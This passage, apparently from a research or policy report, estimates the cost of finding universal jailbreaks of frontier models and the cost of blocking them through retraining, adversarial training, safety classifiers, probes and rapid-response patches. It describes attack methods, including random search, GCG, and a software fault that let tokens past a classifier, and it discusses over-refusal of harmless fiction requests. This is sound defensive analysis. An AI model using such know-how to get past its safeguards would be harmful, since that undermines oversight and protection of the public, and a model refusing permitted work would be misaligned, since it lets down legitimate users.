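If no candidate works, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3, following the statistical rule of thumb that after *n* random trials without a success, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. This gives the $14,200 figure, which means that if this method can find a universal jailbreak at all, doing so will probably cost at least that much. A different method might be far cheaper, so the figure isn't a minimum price for breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

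The bound also looks too high for the attacker it describes. The report gives the same $14,200 whether the attacker screens candidates or runs all 103 requests on each. Against a model that refuses nearly everything, screening would end almost every test after eight requests, so the published formula would give about a thirteenth as much, or roughly $1,100. That is 2 to 11 times the costs for Grok and Gemini, whereas FAR.AI reports a spread of over a hundredfold.

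Counts of working jailbreaks are firmer evidence than these dollar figures because they don't depend on the choice of formula. Random search succeeded 63 times against Grok but never against Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

The estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the cost of collecting the techniques and writing software to combine them. FAR.AI says anyone could find some of the building blocks with about fifteen minutes of searching. Turning them into a working system takes longer, though *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that AI agents can now do much of the programming.

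The test also excludes adaptive attacks, which adjust each attempt in response to the last. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". Timm and colleagues say that searches of this kind cost substantially more than theirs.

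Another problem is that the automated judges missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures in a set of 600 answers that the team labelled by hand. A candidate has to score 75% in the final stage. At those error rates, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fail. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the report's count, and the average cost of finding one is probably lower.

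The problem is worst in biology, where the judges missed a third of true successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average. That estimate comes from just 60 answers, and the threshold wasn't impossible to reach, since ten candidates passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Companies also seem to guard biology more closely. Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 and Gemini blocked between 81% and 100% of biology requests before beginning to answer, but blocked no cyber requests this way. Biology is probably harder to unlock on these two models, but the test can't show that it costs over $14,200.

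Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. A jailbreak that made the model's answers less accurate would be less useful to an attacker. OpenAI's tests suggest that a good jailbreak reduces a model's abilities very little. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, when OpenAI used the best universal jailbreak it had found, and 83.6% without the jailbreak.

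### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort of finding a jailbreak in hours of work by its own specialists. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, put the times at ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one.

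The improvement was less general than that description suggests. The comparison covers two models and certain categories of request. AISI warns that safeguards vary between models, and it found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. In Davies's talk, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. The extra time reflects where companies had put their effort. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097), so more capable models weren't much harder to break in general. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

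Finding a universal jailbreak in 2026 took about as long as the slower cases in 2025. AISI needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

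GPT-5.5 is one of the models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 candidates. The two results are compatible, partly because OpenAI updated the safeguards between the tests. FAR.AI also tested a fixed set of candidates, while a specialist can study a refusal and try something else. A score of zero on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of what six hours of skilled work can achieve.

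Similarly, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before the July launch, often within hours. Some supported long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. However, AISI could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker without this access would need longer, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

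By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI tested the model the following week and found none. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who found it or when. It may be one that AISI found before the launch, so it isn't clear evidence that someone broke the released version.

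OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks was much larger. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, which would cost about $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. The best jailbreak it found let the model solve 10% of CyberGym tasks with the safeguards on, but none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private firms also attacked the system for more than a month. This spending doesn't measure the cost of finding one jailbreak, because a defender wants to find as many as possible, whereas an attacker can stop after the first.

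### How far prices have risen

At an assumed $150 an hour, ten minutes of expert work costs $25, six hours costs $900 and seven hours costs $1,050. By this rough estimate, the labour cost of breaking the best-defended models rose from tens of dollars to about a thousand in 2025, at least for the most closely guarded subjects.

It is harder to tell whether the cost has risen since. The six hours for GPT-5.5 suggest a plateau, but that jailbreak was for cyber and had to keep working through long agent tasks, so it may have been harder to find than the one that took seven hours in 2025. AISI's team also had another year of practice, and a similar number of hours from a more skilled team implies a stronger defence. The team's hourly cost also leaves out the years of experience that make a six-hour result possible; someone new to the work might spend weeks and find nothing.

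At the low end, a flagship model could still be broken in July 2026 for less than $300 in API fees, without an expert choosing the attacks. An attacker who can choose between models would pay the lower price. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in total on Grok 4.5 than on the older version.

FAR.AI's July results predate Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and there are signs that Grok's developer, the weakest company in those results, has since improved. The security company F5 publishes a separate index, which uses a different measure and doesn't estimate the cost of an attack. In August, F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 most secure and Grok 4.5 least secure, much as FAR.AI had. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank Grok 4.7 third,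 two places above Claude Opus 5.

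## The cost of retraining a model to resist attacks

To fix a jailbreak in the model itself, a company has to change the model's weights. It can repeat pre-training from the start, keep the pre-trained model and repeat post-training (which turns a text predictor into an assistant and includes safety training), or briefly fine-tune the finished model on the attacks it wants to block. People call all three retraining, but the computing cost ranges from as little as a few hundred dollars for a fine-tuning run to hundreds of millions for a new pre-training run.

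### Prices of training runs

Companies rarely publish what a flagship model costs to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and computing power, estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours on the H100, an Nvidia processor, by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds electricity, gave the same total. Both methods use the same number of hours, which is based on vague public statements by the developer, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate much more reliable.

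Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and training runs have probably become more expensive since. In an earlier study of 45 leading models, Epoch AI found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, an equivalent run a year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts published estimates up to July 2026, and its most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The chart leaves out models without a published estimate, so it may well miss the most expensive ones.

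Company accounts give a rough check on training costs. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. That total includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that $4.1 billion of it went on research and training, probably most of it on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing bill in 2024 paid for the runs that produced released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, or about $32 million and $27 million for all the models each released in a year.

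If Anthropic's share was like OpenAI's, its final runs in 2025 cost about $400 million in total. The current figure is probably several times higher, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A company that repeats pre-training to make a model safer can reuse the recipe from its earlier experiments, so it pays for a final run rather than the whole research programme. But it also has to repeat post-training, because a model trained from scratch lacks what the old model learned at that stage.

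Nobody publishes the price of a single round of post-training. Grok 4's launch presentation suggested, somewhat ambiguously, that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, took about as much computing time as pre-training, which would put its cost at about $245 million. A round aimed only at safety can be far smaller. Running 1,000 H100s for two weeks, for example, would cost about $670,000. Each unit of computation costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and at most 20% in reinforcement learning.

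Fine-tuning on known attacks is cheap by comparison. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOPs. For a model with a trillion parameters and 10,000 attacks of 1,000 tokens each, that is 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 67 hours on an H100 at a quarter of its peak speed, which costs about $135. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports 67 short corrective runs on smaller models, with up to 72 billion parameters, that took 68 processor-hours in total, or about $2 each at the same rental price. These runs corrected faults other than jailbreaks, such as false answers, and trained only a small add-on while the original weights stayed frozen.

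| Kind of retraining | Rough computing cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run, plus the post-training that follows | $490 million or more | Estimate for Grok 4 |
| Full repeat of post-training | Up to about $245 million | Half of the Grok 4 estimate |
| Post-training for safety only | About $670,000 | Assumes 1,000 H100s for two weeks |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 known attacks | About $135 | Assumes a trillion parameters |

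### The rest of the bill

Fine-tuning a model to resist attacks requires finding attacks to train it on. If each new universal jailbreak takes six hours of expert work, ten would cost $9,000 in labour. That excludes the work of writing the refusals the model should learn and the harmless look-alike requests it should still answer.

Testing the retrained model costs even more. Even a little training can change unrelated behaviour. Canale cites a study in which training on ten harmful examples removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Canale's own runs, training models to avoid false answers also cut the rate at which they chose power-seeking and similar answers by 16 percentage points. That side effect was welcome, but the company has to check for unwelcome ones. Repeating OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol would cost roughly $700,000, about 5,000 times as much as a $135 fine-tuning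 run. A company would presumably run a smaller test after a small change.

Delaying an update also costs money. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, which Nolan also reports, or an average of $12.6 million a day. If the delay lost the company 1% of that revenue, a week of extra testing would cost nearly $900,000, and its revenue has grown a great deal since. The jailbreak also keeps working during the delay, unless the company has blocked it some other way.

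### How adversarial training works

The usual way to teach a model to resist attacks is adversarial training. The defender attacks its own model, trains the model on the results and then starts again, because the model can still be open to new attacks that the first batch didn't include. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used this procedure:

1. Start with a trained model and an empty pool of attacks.
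2. Take 200 ordinary training examples, alter them so as to fool the current model, and add them to the pool.
3. Assemble 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest from ordinary data. Favour recent attacks and those that the model handles worst.
4. Train the model on this set once and save a copy.
5. Go back to step 2 with a slightly stronger attack.

The ordinary examples help the model keep its skill at the task, and the older attacks in the pool help it remember earlier lessons.

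Each round has two costs, searching for attacks and training on them, and the search is usually the larger. Training on one example of *L* tokens costs 6*NL* FLOPs, three times as much as running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass that calculates how to adjust the weights. One iteration of GCG costs as much as that, plus 128 ordinary passes to test candidate changes:

6*NL* + 128 × 2*NL* = 262*NL*

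One iteration of the search on one example takes as much compute as training on 44 examples. In the first round, with about eight iterations on each of 200 examples, the search takes 70 times as much compute as the training. By the last round, with 64 iterations per example, it takes nearly 560 times as much. These multiples are upper estimates because GCG changed only a few tokens at the end of each text, and a defender who stores the computation for the unchanged part can cut the search's compute roughly tenfold. Even then, the search takes much more compute than the training.

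The defender also has to find jailbreaks in ordinary language before it can train on them. At the illustrative price of 76 cents each, 10,000 successful answers cost $7,600. If training on those makes the model ten times harder to break, the next 10,000 cost $76,000. A company attacking its own model would spend less, because it pays for computation rather than the list price, but its costs would grow in the same way.

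*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that avoid the search through possible wordings. CAT alters the embeddings (the numbers that represent the text inside the model), and LAT alters the model's internal activity at later stages. Neither has to test 128 candidate strings, so the compute for each step should be about 6*NL* instead of 262*NL*. According to the paper, CAT is much faster than ordinary adversarial training, and the resistance it gives carries over to attacks made of real text.

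### How size and computing power affect robustness

Howe and colleagues studied what attackers and defenders each gain from the computation they use. They tested two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia comes in ten sizes, all pre-trained on the same data, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion for the study. Qwen2.5 is more modern, and they used its versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

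Most experiments turned these models into classifiers, which choose between two labels. The six tasks were to detect spam, judge whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two replies, pick the more harmless of two replies, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify an example it had previously classified correctly. A seventh task put harmful questions to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

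GCG and the study's two other attacks, RandomToken and BEAST, add a string of tokens to the text. RandomToken tries random strings until one works, and BEAST uses a language model to build its string piece by piece.

Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all the film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one a fiftieth of its size, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger models resisted consistently better only on the harmful questions, where the models had already had safety training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size didn't predict robustness among the seven language models it tested, and that their ranking depended on the measure of success.

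More computation helped the attacker much more predictably. If *p* is the success rate and *κ* the attacker's computation, the results roughly followed

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *bκ*^*a*

where *a* and *b* depend on the model, the task and the attack. The left side is the odds of success. With *a* = 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds, which raises a 1% success rate to about 2% and a 50% rate to 67%. Once most attacks succeed, the share of examples that still resist shrinks as *κ*^(−*a*), a power law like the one Hughes and colleagues reported for best-of-N.

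On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. The trained models also resisted a version of the attack that ran for twice as many iterations as the one used in training. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pre-training computation on each email succeeded half the time. Adversarial training cut that rate to below 10% using a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training computation, as much as the attack would use on ten emails.

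Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round took more. Canale reanalysed the released data to measure how fast the total grows. The target was a GCG success rate of at most 10% on spam, with accuracy on ordinary emails within two points of its starting value. Across eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the computation needed grew as *N*^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pre-training computation grows in proportion to *N* in this family, so the defence's share of it fell as models grew, from about 0.3% for the smallest to 0.03% for the largest. At the rental price used above, the defence costs ten cents for the smallest model and $3 for the largest.

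The same 0.03% of Grok 4's estimated cost would be about $150,000, an affordable sum, but the cost of retraining a spam classifier is a poor guide to the cost of retraining a flagship chatbot. Even within Pythia, the exponent is uncertain. The study gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest only five, and it strengthened the attack more slowly on the small models, which may have inflated their costs. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the interval for the exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87.

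### The exchange rate between attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, which means that the attacker's cost *A* grows with the defender's spending *D* roughly as

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*

The slope *s* was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker's success rate rises if both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender has to use four times as much computation to double the amount the attacker needs, and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold. The slope was even lower against attacks that differed from those in training.

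When model size stays fixed, the attacker gains as both sides use more computation. Larger models shifted the whole trade-off in the defender's favour, and if that continued, attacking a big enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. This helps somewhat if a company's flagship models are growing anyway, but less if it also sells small, cheap models.

The slope compares how fast the two sides' costs grow, not their totals. *D* is a one-off cost that protects against every later attack of the same kind, while *A* is the cost of attacking a single text. With thousands of attackers, the defender's total cost could be lower than theirs even if the slope is well below 1. On the other hand, the study made a new attack for each text, so the exchange rate leaves out universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can find once and reuse.

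The study by Howe and colleagues leaves out most of what people mean by jailbreaking. They never adversarially trained a model that writes answers, and they tested no attack that rewords a request or develops it over a conversation. A classifier fails completely when it picks the wrong label, whereas a jailbroken chatbot still has to produce correct and usable instructions. However, using classifiers gave the study an unambiguous test of success and let it cover models that differ a thousandfold in size. The results apply more directly to the safety classifiers that companies place around their models than to the models themselves.

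### Attacks that the model has not met

Adversarial training rewards a model for resisting the attacks it is trained on, which may be easiest to do by detecting a superficial feature they share. If every attack ends in a string of nonsense, the model can learn to refuse prompts that end that way. It may then be no better at resisting attacks that look different.

In transfer tests by Howe and colleagues, training against GCG also protected models of all sizes from BEAST, a weaker attack that likewise puts its adversarial string at the end of the text. When the string was placed 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. With the string at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Training on a weak attack helped little against a strong one. Canale found that after training on RandomToken, no version of any Pythia model brought GCG's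 success rate down to 10%, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

Retraining a model to resist an attack is much easier when a company has seen the attack, and Canale's experiments with backdoors give a rough idea of how much easier. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only after a certain trigger. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without that knowledge, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes. The backdoor may have been unusually hard to remove, because it sat in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit. The numbers may also differ for jailbreaks, which aren't planted behaviours.

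Two papers report more encouraging results. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate different pieces of a text to one another. Trained only on harmful requests without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, almost exactly the same as when its training included handwritten jailbreaks and GCG strings. *CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to find its own rewordings, then trains the defender on those. This gave broader protection than training on the output of PAIR. Both results come from tests on collections of attacks, though, not from a specialist attacking the retrained model.

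### Lost abilities and extra refusals

The training in *CHASE* gives broader protection, but it also makes the model refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the trained model refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or presented a safe subject as a game or story. Even in factual categories, the paper reports only that the model answered more than 60%. The paper argues that these refusals are also a strength, because jailbreaks so often use fiction and role-play. That is a reasonable defence for a model that answers strangers' chemistry questions, but a company that sells a general assistant would lose novelists, teachers and game designers as customers.

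Smaller losses can add up too. The version of *AttentionSwitch* trained on plain requests refused about 10% of the requests in an over-refusal test and 1.5% of ordinary harmless requests. On a billion harmless requests, 1.5% is 15 million refusals. Some customers would leave, and if each refusal lost the company a two-cent sale, the lost sales would total $300,000, more than 2,000 times the computing cost of the fine-tuning run in the table.

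Safety training can make a model less capable as well as more likely to refuse requests. Researchers call the loss of capability the alignment tax. Canale's review describes it in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that did worse on some language tests after training on human feedback. Mixing in some of the original pre-training greatly reduced the loss. In another study in the review, training on human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. In Canale's own runs, the smallest model fit this pattern, losing so much general knowledge during correction that it met the target in only one run out of six. For flagship models, extra refusals are therefore probably a bigger problem than lost capability.

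### Removing dangerous material before training

A company can keep dangerous material out of pre-training by first having a smaller model scan the training data and flag passages on topics such as making nerve agents.

Running the filter over the training data takes little compute. A filter with *n* parameters uses about 2*nD* FLOPs to read *D* tokens, while training a main model with *N* parameters on them uses about 6*ND*, so filtering increases the compute by a fraction *n*/(3*N*). For a filter with one billion parameters and a model with 100 billion, the increase is a third of one percent. If the company was about to train a new model anyway, it pays for little more than this extra compute and the work of deciding what to remove. If it wants to filter in response to a jailbreak, it has to pay for a whole training run, as given in the first row of the table.

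Filtering the training data reduces what an attacker gains from any jailbreak, including those nobody has discovered, though it doesn't make jailbreaks harder to find. It also gives open-weight models some protection, since a model can't reveal facts it never learned. But an attacker can paste the missing material into the prompt or let the model look it up, and a capable model may work out some of it from general science. The filter will also remove some harmless text and make the model worse at related subjects. This problem is probably worst for hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge about software flaws to fix them as attackers need to exploit them.

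### Letting the model reason for longer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can let them devote more of that reasoning to whether the request is safe. Howe and colleagues cite *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) as suggesting that more computation at this stage reliably improves resistance to attacks. The extra reasoning requires no new training, and the company can change the amount overnight.

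Extra reasoning adds to the cost of every request. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning cost four cents, so a two-cent exchange becomes a six-cent one. That triples the price of ordinary users' questions as well as an attacker's failed attempts. Over a billion requests, the extra reasoning would cost $40 million at list price.

The comparison with adversarial training depends on traffic. Generating *R* extra tokens for each of *Q* requests takes about 2*NRQ* FLOPs. If adversarial training costs a share *f* of pre-training, or 6*fND*, the two cost the same when

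*Q* = 3*fD* / *R*

The break-even point doesn't depend on the size of the model. With Canale's 0.03% for *f*, 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 1,000 tokens of extra reasoning per request, it is nine million requests. A popular model would pass that very quickly. If the company reserves the extra reasoning for the 1% of requests that look suspicious, the break-even point rises to 900 million.

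## The cost of blocking attacks without retraining

Besides having a model reason for longer, a company can add a safety classifier or make an existing one stricter, send certain topics to a weaker model, or limit what an account may do. These measures all leave the model's weights unchanged, so the company doesn't have to check whether they have damaged the model's other abilities.

### How a company builds a safety classifier

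Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method Anthropic developed for its Claude models:

1. Write a policy. Anthropic calls it a constitution, and it lists permitted as well as prohibited content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the prohibited side covers buying restricted chemicals, and the permitted side covers high-school chemistry. Without the permitted side, the classifier would block far more harmless questions.
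2. Generate training examples. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rephrases them or disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and a model invents further attacks. Ordinary harmless requests go into the mix too.
3. Train the classifiers, which are themselves small language models. One screens the user's input. Another screens the output and gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer halfway through.
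4. Set the threshold, the score above which the system blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks and more harmless requests.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, so it is trained to predict after each token whether the whole answer will be harmful. The training loss adds up the errors over all tokens. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations by no more than half a percentage point, with looser limits on two other sets.

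Writing the policy is hardest where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. For the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides requests into four categories. It blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which professional testers also do. It intends to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth category, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin.

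To patch the system, a company changes the policy or adds examples, retrains the classifier and swaps it in. Training a classifier with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about five hours on one H100, or $11 at the rental price used above. Staff time costs much more. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened the restriction. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the policy, consulted experts, regenerated the training data, and retrained and checked the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

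### What the first version achieved and cost

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

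The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. Paying only for results made the red-teaming cheap, but people paid only if they succeed may give up sooner than a determined attacker would.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, caused by a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. In a later summary, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty on the first version produced one universal jailbreak, which may be this case or one from another contest.

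The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, with smaller classifiers and a policy limited to chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

These results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the version with acceptable drawbacks faced only automated tests. The 0.38-point increase also represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With the prototype's broader policy, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much. Each additional subject a company guards is likely to add false positives.

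Partial protection can still greatly reduce an attacker's chance of getting help with every step of a long project. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is then 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and an attacker who can look up a missing step elsewhere will have a better chance of completing the process.

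### Cheaper screening with cascades and probes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first broke the older design. Its two classifiers worked separately, so an attacker could write a request and shape its answer so that neither looked harmful without the other. Such disguises also make the model perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could preserve still more of the model's ability.

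The replacement, an exchange classifier, evaluates the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to run it less often.

A cascade puts a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. The cheap one screens everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. If it costs *c*₁ per request, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of requests goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

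*c* = *c*₁ + *ec*₂

False alarms at the first stage do little damage, because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In the first cascade, *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *e* was about 10%, so the first-stage classifier accounted for 77% of the computation. The system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Much of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which would have cut computation threefold without a cascade.

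The way to save more was therefore to make the first stage nearly free. A model produces large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(harmful) = *σ*(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are learned from examples, and *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed *ψ* to write its answer, so the multiplication is the only extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, some 21,000 times as many.

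A simple probe gives too many false alarms, because one odd token can push the score over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave the most weight to the highest scores, so that training didn't penalise the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as the small classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% to the classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block.

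| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the usual detail. Red-teamers found only one in the final system, after about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, and it failed on at least one of the eight questions. At $150 an hour, their time was worth about $260,000. The person who succeeded spent 30 hours, or $4,500, but attackers can't know in advance which of them will succeed.

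The saving in computing is better established than the gain in robustness. If the final system were only as strong as the cascade before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be 48%. Even at the older design's rate, that chance would be 12%. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but each red-teamer makes many similar attempts, so if anything it overstates the evidence for a gain. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper came out, AISI announced its automated attack on the best-defended systems.

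Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4 traffic, which is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from two studies with different policies and traffic. Within the newer study, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

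### Patching from a few observed attacks

Somebody will eventually get past any classifier, and the company then has perhaps one example of the attack to learn from. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a single example can provide. They tried six published jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a classifier that screened its input.

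For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 variants of the observed attack that made other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same. The success rate of the same strategies on new requests fell by 99.6%. The success rate of altered versions that were not in the training data, such as the same trick with a different encoding, fell by 93.6%.

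Most of the protection came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues instead trained the classifier on copies of the single example, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% after training on the variants. They also tried filters that match patterns of text, which blocked the known attacks well but were much less effective against altered ones.

This kind of patch blocks an attack strategy and its close relatives, which is more than a single attack but less than a whole class. The study didn't test it on a seventh strategy of which it had no example. A classifier trained on a policy has a broader target, the harmful content itself. The two approaches are easy to combine because new attack variants can be added directly to the policy classifier's training data. Anthropic's June 2026 patch for Fable 5 brought extra false positives, so a real patch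 may not keep refusals as steady as the study's patches did.

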